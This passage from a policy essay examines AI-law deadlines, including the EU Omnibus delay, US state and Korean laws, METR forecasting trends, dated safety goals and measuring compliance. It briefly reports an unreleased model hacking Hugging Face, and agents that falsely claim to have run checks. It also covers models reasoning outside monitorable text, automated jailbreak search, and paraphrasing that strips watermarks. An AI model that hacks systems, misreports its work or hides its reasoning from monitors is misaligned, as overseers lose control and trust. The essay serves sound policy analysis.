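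The Council and Parliament removed the mechanism and turned the backstops into fixed dates. Parliament adopted its position on March 26, 2026 by 569 votes to 45. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* gives "predictability and legal certainty" as the reason for the fixed dates. Under the Commission's plan, a company might have had only six months' notice. CADE Project's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called this a "moving target".

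*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes how businesses disagreed about when the duties should start. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted them to wait for standards and official guidance. Two telecommunications associations wanted the duties to start a full year after the standards. The trade association for Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta asked for the two fixed dates that became law. A large company can probably prepare without a standard if it knows the date, while a small one would rather have instructions to follow.

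The fixed dates also have drawbacks. The duties can't start earlier if the standards are ready sooner, and they will start without standards if the drafters are late again. Legislators could pass another extension, but this one took eight months from proposal to law. At that pace, a new proposal would be needed by about April 2027 to move the December 2027 date in time.

Companies also waited a long time for certainty. Parliament gave final approval on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on June 29. The law appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, nine days before the original date. As with the car limits in 1973, the late postponement penalized companies that had prepared, which will make the December 2027 date a little harder to believe.

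### The argument over the delay

Supporters of the delay argued that starting on time would have been expensive and uneven. Without standards, thousands of companies would each have had to guess what the law required, and authorities in different countries might have judged the same product differently. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said industry had asked for more time because the standards and guidelines were late. Banks, which use AI to decide on loans, also welcomed the delay (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*).

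The Commission estimated that the new high-risk timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to Niestadt. But it made no separate impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical, so it did not estimate the harm to people whom a badly made system might wrongly turn down for a job or a loan during the extra sixteen months. That harm might be small, since existing anti-discrimination and data protection laws still apply, but without an estimate it is hard to say whether the delay was worth it.

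Consumer and civil rights groups opposed the delay. The EU's data protection bodies acknowledged the practical problems, but Pingen reports in the legal journal eucrim that they also worried about people's rights while AI was changing so quickly. They asked legislators to consider keeping the original dates for some duties, such as transparency. The final law kept those dates for most of the general transparency duties but postponed the transparency duties in the high-risk rules.

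The delay also means that more systems can qualify for a lasting exemption. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system that went on sale before the start date, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. According to the regulation's preamble, selling a single unit in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting the requirements. Under the original date, a tool had to be on sale before August 2026 to be exempt.

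Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Many other systems will eventually lose the exemption because their makers update the software. But the exemption still gives companies a reason to launch just before the deadline and then change as little as possible. The model-year rule in the 1970 Clean Air Act guarded against a similar tactic.

Raposo criticizes the Omnibus for delaying the high-risk duties without fixing them. Consumer groups wanted those duties to start sooner, whereas Raposo thinks they are excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". This seems largely right about hiring and credit software, whose makers face much the same requirements as before, only later. It is less fair to the Omnibus as a whole, which also moved most of the AI rules for machinery into a separate law, weakened a duty to train staff and added a ban.

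The value of the delay depends on how the EU uses the extra time. The Omnibus doesn't require companies to finish any part of the high-risk work before December 2027. American railroads, by contrast, had to install all their train-control hardware two years before their final deadline. The Omnibus does set some new deadlines for the Commission, which must publish guidelines on how the act fits with product-safety laws by August 1, 2027, and guidance on monitoring systems after sale by September 2, 2027. If the Commission meets the second deadline, makers of hiring software will have three months to act on the monitoring guidance.

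### Colorado, California and South Korea

Other legislatures have had similar trouble, and they dealt with it in different ways.

| Law | First start date | What changed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act | February 1, 2026 | Start moved twice, main duties replaced | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| California's AI Transparency Act | January 1, 2026 | Start moved to August 2, 2026 | Start date has passed |
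| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 22, 2026 | No fines for at least a year | In force |

Colorado's 2024 law was the first broad state law on AI that helps make important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. They would also have needed risk-management programs, impact assessments and annual reviews, as Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* explains.

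Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite reservations. In August 2025 he called a special session to change it because he was worried about the cost to businesses and to state and local governments. Legislators couldn't agree on a compromise, so they moved the start date to June 30, 2026, according to Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025).

Colorado's legislators used the extra time to rewrite their AI law. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that in May 2026 they passed a bill that delayed the law again and repealed large parts of it. The bill lowered the law's requirements by removing the duty of care, the risk programs and the impact assessments. IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* reports that these were mainly replaced by requirements to disclose a system's intended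 and harmful uses, the kinds of data it was trained on, and how users should oversee it.

One weakness of the new schedule is that companies may not see some of the final rules until the day they have to start following them. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes that the state's attorney general has until the day the law takes effect to adopt the required rules on what companies must tell people after a decision goes against them.

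Cost and politics seem to explain Colorado's retreat better than missing standards do. President Donald Trump criticized the state's law by name in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. Companies did have something to work from, because the original law referred them to a risk-management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published in 2023.

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942 of 2024) is narrower than Colorado's law and covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio the systems produce, let users add a visible label, and offer a free tool that recognizes the system's own output. A violation can cost $5,000, and each day counts as a separate violation, so a breach that lasted a year could cost about $1.8 million.

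In October 2025 California moved the law's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026, the same day as the EU's marking duty. The EU later gave systems already on the market four more months, so the dates no longer match for those systems. California also extended the law to more companies, with later dates. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must show users the marks, and from 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must offer a way to mark authentic recordings. Each duty starts after the one it depends on, since platforms can't show marks until someone has put them in the files.

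South Korea kept the start date of its AI law but suspended the fines. The AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. It requires companies to tell users about certain AI systems, label generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care or hiring. It also sets safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation. A 2025 bill would have postponed the regulatory duties by three years, but the legislature didn't adopt it. The science ministry instead promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

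A grace period like this has some advantages over a later deadline. Companies are already legally required to comply, the ministry can see where they struggle, and it can end the grace period without a new law. But the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so suspending it changed little for large companies. A firm that ignores the law today mainly risks bad publicity.

### Whether the harder duties slipped more

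Companies can comply with some of these rules immediately, for example by putting a notice on a chatbot. Other rules require a technical method that experts have not agreed on. If missing methods cause delays, we would expect the deadlines for these rules to have been pushed back more. Marking AI-generated content falls in between, because methods exist but companies and regulators still disagree about how well they work.

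| What the company needs | Duty | Delay so far |
|---|---|---|
| Only to disclose something | EU chatbot notices | None |
| | EU documentation for general-purpose models | None |
| | South Korea's notices to users | None, but no fines yet |
| | Colorado's notices about AI decisions | 11 months |
| A marking method | EU, new systems | None |
| | EU, systems already on the market | 4 months |
| | California | 7 months |
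| A method not yet agreed | EU high-risk systems, by use | 16 months |
| | EU high-risk systems in products | 12 months |
| | Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination | 5 months, then repealed |
| | EU risk duties for the largest models | None |

The dates have followed the expected pattern. Most disclosure duties started on time, marking slipped by months, and three of the four duties in the last group either slipped by a year or more or were dropped. California's SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure, also started on time.

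However, the eleven rows come from only four laws, so they are not all independent tests. The dates in the two EU high-risk rows moved for the same reasons and in the same vote. The duties in the last group are also the most expensive and affect the most companies, so lobbying against them would have been strongest even if every standard had been ready.

The Omnibus contains some evidence that cost mattered separately. Since February 2025 the AI Act had required companies to make sure that their staff understood the AI they used. Companies could do this without a European standard, but the EU still weakened the duty. Companies now only have to take measures to support their staff's learning. The Commission had proposed removing the duty from companies altogether, which it expected to save them about €223 million. That was more than its highest estimate of the savings from the high-risk delay.

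Colorado's notices are an exception. The original law already required some disclosure, but it set one start date for nearly everything, so when legislators postponed the difficult parts, they postponed the notices too. The EU could keep its chatbot date because it had a separate date for high-risk systems. A legislature that expects to struggle with one part of an AI law can protect the rest from delay by giving each part its own date.

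The EU's new ban on nudification tools suggests that a technical duty can also have a short deadline if methods for meeting it already exist. A general image generator breaks the law if it foreseeably produces nudified images and its maker hasn't taken reasonable safety measures. The regulation lists possible measures, including removing harmful training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Developers already use all of these. The EU gave developers only about eighteen weeks to comply, counted from the day the Omnibus took effect. The ban is a few days old, so it is too early to know how many of them have complied.

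The last row of the table, on the duty to reduce "systemic" risks, is the most relevant to frontier AI. There is no agreed way to measure those risks, but the EU could keep the date partly because the duty is so broad. Developers largely choose the tests, so they can nearly always point to some assessment on the day such a duty begins. Keeping the date is therefore weak evidence that the models became safer.

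## Whether AI progress can be forecast well enough to set dates

A legislature that sets a date for an AI law is also forecasting what AI will be able to do on that date. The EU adopted its high-risk rules in 2024 and has to hope they will suit the software that companies sell in December 2027. Congress expected fusion power and cellulosic fuel far too soon, but AI forecasters have recently tended to expect progress too late.

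### Who underestimated AI, and by how much

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public was among the furthest off, along with superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting world events. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have worked well.

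| Question | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard math problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task models complete 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
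| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open math problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The researchers in the last row were about 28 years off. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of such a result by December 2027.

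Todd offers two explanations for these errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the slow and fast trends, but the fast trend continued. Todd also hadn't fully appreciated how progress on a logarithmic scale shows up in test scores. When progress is exponential, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

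Todd's five formal forecasts are a small sample. Three fell within the stated range, and most of the questions depended on whether the same fast trend would continue. If the trend slows in 2027, forecasters who have since adjusted to it could all overestimate progress.

Progress has so far been slower than in *AI 2027*, a prominent scenario by the AI Futures Project that described superintelligence arriving during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75 percent. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. But for a law about hacking or weapons, ability matters more than economic effects, because one capable user can do great harm long before most businesses have adopted the technology.

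Legislators may find it awkward that some of the better forecasts of AI progress came from the companies they want to regulate. In the 1970s, carmakers told the EPA that clean technology would take longer than it did. AI companies, by contrast, have reason to overstate how fast capabilities will improve, since investors like rapid progress.

### How METR measures task length

Many AI forecasts rely on a trend published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. Length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task, not the time the AI spends on it.

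METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write such a curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. If h were 20 hours and k were 1, the model would succeed 80 percent of the time on five-hour tasks, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes. A 20-hour horizon is therefore compatible with frequent failures on much shorter jobs.

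In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

At that pace, the length of tasks models can complete would double about 6.7 times (24 / 3.6) in the two years between a law's passage and its effective date, a roughly hundredfold increase (2^6.7). The table shows how much this result depends on the pace. The pace in the middle row is calculated from just two points, one hour in March 2025 and 27 hours twenty months later, and the last row uses the slower trend from 2019 to 2025.

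| Time per doubling | Doublings in two years | Growth | Horizon, starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 6.7 | 102-fold | 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work |
| 4.2 months | 5.7 | 52-fold | 1,400 hours, or 8 months |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11-fold | 290 hours, or 7 weeks |

A legislature writing a law with dated, binding AI targets today would not know whether to prepare for a model that can do seven weeks of work or one that can do more than a year of it.

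The pace could also change again, because AI now does some of the research that improves AI. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes a METR assessment which found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Legislators can't easily check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

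### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of that size would move a forecast date by only about four months.

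Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, shows how confusing the measurements can be. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a time horizon of 24 hours. Soon afterwards METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in March Cotra wrote that the forecast already seemed much too conservative. But METR's estimate had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, which suggests the original forecast was about right, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

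METR has to keep changing the tasks because models outgrow them. In January 2026, METR acknowledged that its test suite had relatively few tasks the newest models couldn't do, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

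The most serious limit is the kind of task measured. METR's original suite covers mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can usually score them. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are also easy to check.

Models do worse at ordinary work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours, which implies a 50 percent horizon of very roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's figure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

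*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is much larger at 80 percent success. Naam's ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam compares these with 26.7 hours, a figure extrapolated from other benchmarks, and gets a gap of more than a hundredfold. That comparison seems to overstate the gap, because METR measured about 27 hours only at 50 percent success. If the 80 percent horizon is near the six hours that Todd predicted for the end of 2026, the gap is about thirtyfold. Some of the workplace tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Even so, a thirtyfold gap is nearly five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at METR's pace.

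The trend is probably most useful for forecasting dangerous abilities that resemble those METR tests, such as breaking into a computer, where the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt worked and try again. It is a poorer guide to when a model could run a company or win an election campaign.

### Why fixed thresholds age

The falling cost of AI creates another problem for a law that takes years to come into force. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

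If the cost of a given result kept falling 13-fold a year, $1,000 worth of AI work would cost about $6 after two years. In practice, the decline slows after AI first reaches a given level of performance, from about 75-fold a year at the start to about 4.7-fold a year two years later. Companies may also be selling some of this work at a loss.

As AI gets cheaper, the meaning of a threshold can change even if its wording doesn't. Karnofsky's proposed threshold for weapons advice is based on an attacker with $50,000 to spend. Two years later, the same money could pay for far more attempts, longer reasoning and more checking. A model that was below the threshold when the legislature voted might exceed it by the time the law took effect.

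Legislators should not apply the 13-fold figure to compute thresholds, though, for example by dividing the American threshold of 10^26 operations by 13 every year. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Epoch measured the cost of running models. That cost is separate from training computation and can fall because of cheaper chips, lower profit margins or smaller models. A developer may even use more computation in training to make a small model good enough to replace a large one, which lowers the cost of each answer.

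A compute threshold becomes outdated as training methods improve and budgets grow. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a developer could match a 10^26-operation model with about 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover the new model. Larger training budgets would also bring more developers over the threshold, including some whose models were no longer near the frontier. The EU's AI Act deals with this by letting the European Commission revise its threshold without a new law.

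Thresholds based on test scores also become outdated. In August 2025, a legislator could have chosen a score of 90 percent on FrontierMath as a sign of very advanced AI that was still years away. Todd forecast at the time that models would score 97 percent in 2030, and they passed 90 percent within about a year.

### Dates for safety research

Companies have also set dated goals for making AI safe. The table includes one goal for capability, as a comparison.

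| Goal | Set | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2023 | July 2027 | OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 |
| Anthropic: interpretability that reliably detects most model problems | April 2025 | 2027 | Not yet reliable enough |
| Anthropic: an automated search for jailbreaks that matches outside testers | February 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Met in October 2026 |
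| OpenAI: an automated research intern | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 | Met |

In 2023, OpenAI gave its "superalignment" project four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The project aimed to build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, then use many copies of it to work out how to control much smarter systems. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left in May 2024. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. As with fusion, the people who set the date did not keep up the effort it assumed, so the episode can't show whether four years would have been enough.

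Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's goal in the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes Anthropic's interpretability work as of December 3, 2026. The team used to concentrate on explaining a model's mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult, and now focuses more on work likely to improve safety within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are working better, and Anthropic runs monitors based on them, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made.

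Amodei's goal could still be met, since detecting a problem doesn't require a complete explanation of the model, and the new focus may help. But it would be hard to tell whether the tools had found "most" problems without knowing how many there were.

Lindsey's update also suggests that safety methods may not improve steadily. One way to catch bad behavior is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works. Anthropic found that its Mythos 5.2 model could solve more problems than earlier models without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. If a legislature required this kind of monitoring from 2028, it might work less well by then than when the law passed.

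Anthropic met its narrower goal about three months early. The goal, described in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, was to automate the search for weaknesses in the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. The automated search had to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Anthropic called this a research problem and had only "moderate confidence" of success, but it had a technical approach in mind and results to compare against. Anthropic chose the test and judged the result itself, and a better search for weaknesses doesn't make the filters unbreakable. Still, this dated safety goal had a clear test for completion, which the two broader goals lacked.

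### Whether safety research can keep up

OpenAI's goal of building an automated intern suggests that safety work might also get faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it says could also work on alignment.

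By Anthropic's account, its automated search for jailbreaks found at least as much as outside testers, so companies can already automate some safety work. But that search has a clear measure of success, because an attempt either gets past the filter or doesn't. Much of the remaining safety work is finding failures that nobody has measured, and AI seems much weaker at that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of them useful.

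Faster safety research is not enough if capability grows faster still. As an illustration, suppose that the danger from the newest model grows in proportion to its time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months, while safety research halves the danger every s months. After t months the danger, relative to today's, is

2^(t/3.6 − t/s).

| Safety research halves the danger every | Danger after two years, relative to today |
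|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.4 |
| 3.6 months | 1 |
| 6 months | 6 |
| 12 months | 25 |

An extra year made the carmakers' job easier, because engines didn't get dirtier while engineers worked on the catalyst, but in the last two rows an extra year makes the job harder. If AI doubled the speed of both kinds of research, the third row would rise from 6 to 40, because the gap between capability and safety would grow twice as fast. Automated safety research helps close the gap only if it speeds up safety more than capability.

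Real danger won't follow a formula this simple, and nobody knows the value of s. Forecasters have years of imperfect data on time horizons, but no comparable series for safety. A legislature could therefore roughly guess what models will be able to do in two years, but it would have little basis for saying when the newest ones will be safe.

A law could make the problem easier by setting the date for a fixed level of capability. For example, it could require models with a time horizon of up to 30 hours to pass a given safety test by January 2029. Researchers' target would then stay the same, and each year of work would bring them closer to it. More capable models would need a separate rule, such as a ban on releasing them until they passed their own test. Otherwise, developers could avoid the 2029 test by building a more capable model.

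## Whether compliance with an AI target can be measured

A law that requires AI models to pass a safety test by January 2029 is only as good as the test. To check a car against a limit in grams per mile, a laboratory puts it on rollers, runs it through a fixed schedule of speeds and measures the exhaust. The result is either over or under the limit. The table shows what makes such a measurement possible and how much of that is in place for three possible AI targets.

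| What a target needs | Car exhaust | Help with making weapons | Honest behavior | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A defined property | Grams of pollutant per mile | An amateur's chance of success | Clear only in narrow cases | A detector finds the mark |
| A repeatable test | Yes | Only for easier substitutes | Only in narrow cases | Yes |
| A pass mark | In law | Proposed | None agreed | Proposed |
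| Known error rates | Yes | No | No | For some methods |
| An independent tester | Anyone who can get a car | If the developer allows it | If the developer allows it | If the tester can use the detector |

### Dangerous capabilities

The property to be measured is fairly clear here, and Karnofsky's threshold of a 10 percent chance of success provides a pass mark. But the tests that are safe to run give ambiguous results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted by Machine Herald (2026), says several developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that their models would meaningfully help novices.

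A cautious company can act on a result like that, but it is of little use to a regulator who has to prove a violation. A court would want to know how often harmless models test as dangerous. To measure that, researchers would need a set of models already known to be harmless or dangerous, and they don't have one.

Results also depend on how the tester sets up the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one model on a set of unfamiliar games. The model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. The higher-scoring run also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. The games don't measure a dangerous skill, but if a law had required safeguards at 80 percent, the developer could have cited the lower score and the regulator the higher one.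 A law could specify a single set-up, but the test could then understate what the model can do for a criminal who uses a better one.

Tests also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. The games came out in March 2026, according to the blogger Simon Willison, and R&D World reports that every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch. About six months later, the best score was almost perfect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath and 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and describes such results as the most these tests can measure. Such a test can still show that a model has crossed a low threshold, but not how much more capable next year's model is.

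Evaluators therefore keep writing harder tests, as METR has for its time horizons. This helps research but makes a legal target harder to apply, because models released two years apart may not have been tested on the same tasks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, considers capability evaluations "not on track" for the role people expect them to play. It has offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million to improve them.

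### Honest behavior

One difficulty in measuring compliance with an honesty target is that deception and error can look the same from outside. A false answer is deceptive only if the model's internal processing reached the right answer but the model output a different one. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) say in *TASTE* that detecting deception is hard to measure because it depends on correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to a model.

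A narrower target would be easier to measure. For example, a tester could give a programming agent 10,000 jobs and count how often it reports running a check that the computer's logs show it never ran. A legislature could then set a limit, such as one false report in 1,000 jobs. But a model could meet that limit and still mislead people about other things.

Developers mostly write their own tests of this kind. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as its best-aligned model, and designed a new evaluation for it based on the incident in which an unreleased model hacked Hugging Face. Testing for a failure that has already happened is sensible, but OpenAI chose the scenario and reported the result itself, which is weaker evidence than an independent test would provide.

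Many safety questions can't be answered by checking a log. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says that researchers need benchmarks for tasks without a single verifiable answer, such as giving research advice. Testers have to rely on expert judgment for these tasks, and *TASTE* gives some idea of how reliable that judgment is.

The study by Baig and colleagues used 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, all written by an AI model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study kept only scores that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts 60 percent of the time. Another experienced researcher would agree with the experts an estimated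 77 percent of the time, and guessing would match them 50 percent of the time.

With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 may have done little better than chance. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the model used little computation. More time and computation might have raised both figures.

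Judging a model's honesty is different from choosing between research proposals, but a regulator deciding whether a company's safety argument is good enough would face a problem similar to the latter. For that regulator, the human figure matters more than the AI one. Even on pairs where the difference had seemed clear, another expert would have disagreed nearly one time in four. Before the discussions and the filtering, estimated agreement was only 53 percent. A company that failed such an assessment could therefore reasonably ask for another examiner.

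### A pass mark for watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a generator puts into text, images or sound so that a detector can recognize them as AI-made. Watermarking is the most measurable of the three targets because testers know which items they marked. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) propose requiring that, after the content has been altered in ordinary ways, the detector still find at least 90 percent of marked items and wrongly flag no more than 1 percent of unmarked ones.

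Suppose a website receives 10,000 items, of which 1,000 are AI-made and carry the mark. A detector that exactly meets the pass threshold finds 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 9,000 items, which is 90 false alarms. About 9 percent of the 990 items it flags are therefore not AI-made. If only 100 of the 10,000 items were AI-made, the detector would find 90 of them and raise 99 false alarms, so more than half of the items it flagged would not be AI-made.

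A pass mark needs both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything finds every marked item. Nemecek and colleagues show how much the detector's setting matters in their tests of AudioSeal, Meta's audio watermark. In a small trial at the published setting, the detector missed four of five clips after the researchers added noise. In a larger trial, they chose a more sensitive setting that allowed about 1 percent false alarms on unaltered sound, and the detector found 93.4 percent.

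The larger trial used about 500 marked and 500 unmarked items for each of four methods. The table applies the trial's results to the website example, assuming that someone has altered all 10,000 items in the same way.

| Method and alteration | Marked items found | False-alarm rate | Found, of 1,000 | False alarms, of 9,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed pass mark | 90% | 1% | 900 | 90 |
| Google's text mark, paraphrased | 6.4% | 2.4% | 64 | 216 |
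| Google's text mark, summarized | 32.9% | 27.5% | 329 | 2,475 |
| Meta's sound mark, played faster | 2.8% | 3.2% | 28 | 288 |
| Meta's sound mark, noise added | 93.4% | 0.0% | 934 | 0 |
| Meta's image mark, compressed | 100% | 0.2% | 1,000 | 18 |
| Meta's image mark, noise added | 100% | 1.2% | 1,000 | 108 |
| Meta's video mark, played faster | 100% | 1.0% | 1,000 | 90 |
| Meta's video mark, noise added | 97.8% | 1.4% | 978 | 126 |

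Image and video watermarks survive ordinary handling well, but the text watermark doesn't. Its detector found only 86.6 percent of watermarked texts even before any alteration. The audio detector did no better than chance on clips that had been sped up. The researchers tested the methods on openly available models, so results for the companies' own products might differ.

Two of the results that look like passes, for images and video with added noise, are slightly above the 1 percent limit for false alarms. They correspond to 6 and 7 false alarms in 500 items, where the limit allows 5, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance. A law would therefore have to specify how many items to test and how much to allow for chance. Nemecek and colleagues also propose a stricter standard for critical uses, with 95 percent detection and 0.1 percent false alarms. If a detector raises no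 false alarms on n unmarked items, its true false alarm rate is very likely below 3/n, so showing a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 unmarked items with no false alarms.

In another experiment, the researchers had a second AI model paraphrase text that a first one had marked. The detector then found the original mark in only about 5 to 7 percent of the texts. When the second model added its own mark, that mark's detector found it about 40 percent of the time. Marked text would usually escape detection if someone paraphrased it with a model that doesn't mark its output, so a duty that covers only the biggest developers would be easy to evade.

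### A duty without a number

The EU and California have both made watermarking or similar marking a legal duty, but neither has set a threshold for compliance. California requires a disclosure that is permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires "low error rates" but gives no figure. Until recognized benchmarks emerge, companies test their systems against their own benchmarks and can choose whether to involve independent experts.

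The Code lists paraphrasing among the ordinary edits a mark should survive, again as far as technically feasible. If a regulator found that one company's text mark survived paraphrasing only 6 percent of the time, the company could reply that its own benchmark shows low error rates and that nobody else does better. The regulator would then have to prove that a better mark was feasible. If there were a required minimum survival rate, it would need only the test result.

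A company that hasn't signed the Code must show compliance another way, and national authorities judge whether that is adequate, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026). Without a common numerical standard, authorities in two countries could disagree about whether the same detector is adequate.

The EU had a reasonable excuse for not setting a pass mark for text. If it had demanded 90 percent for paraphrased text, the text-marking method in this trial would have failed badly, and regulators would have had to ban popular products or ignore the rule. The Code asks for two layers of marking, a watermark and a signed label in the file's data, where the file format allows it. Nemecek and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that an attacker with unlimited resources can remove any watermark, so a pass mark can only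 cover a stated list of alterations. But these problems don't explain the lack of a pass mark for images and video, where the tested methods already come close to the proposed one or meet it.

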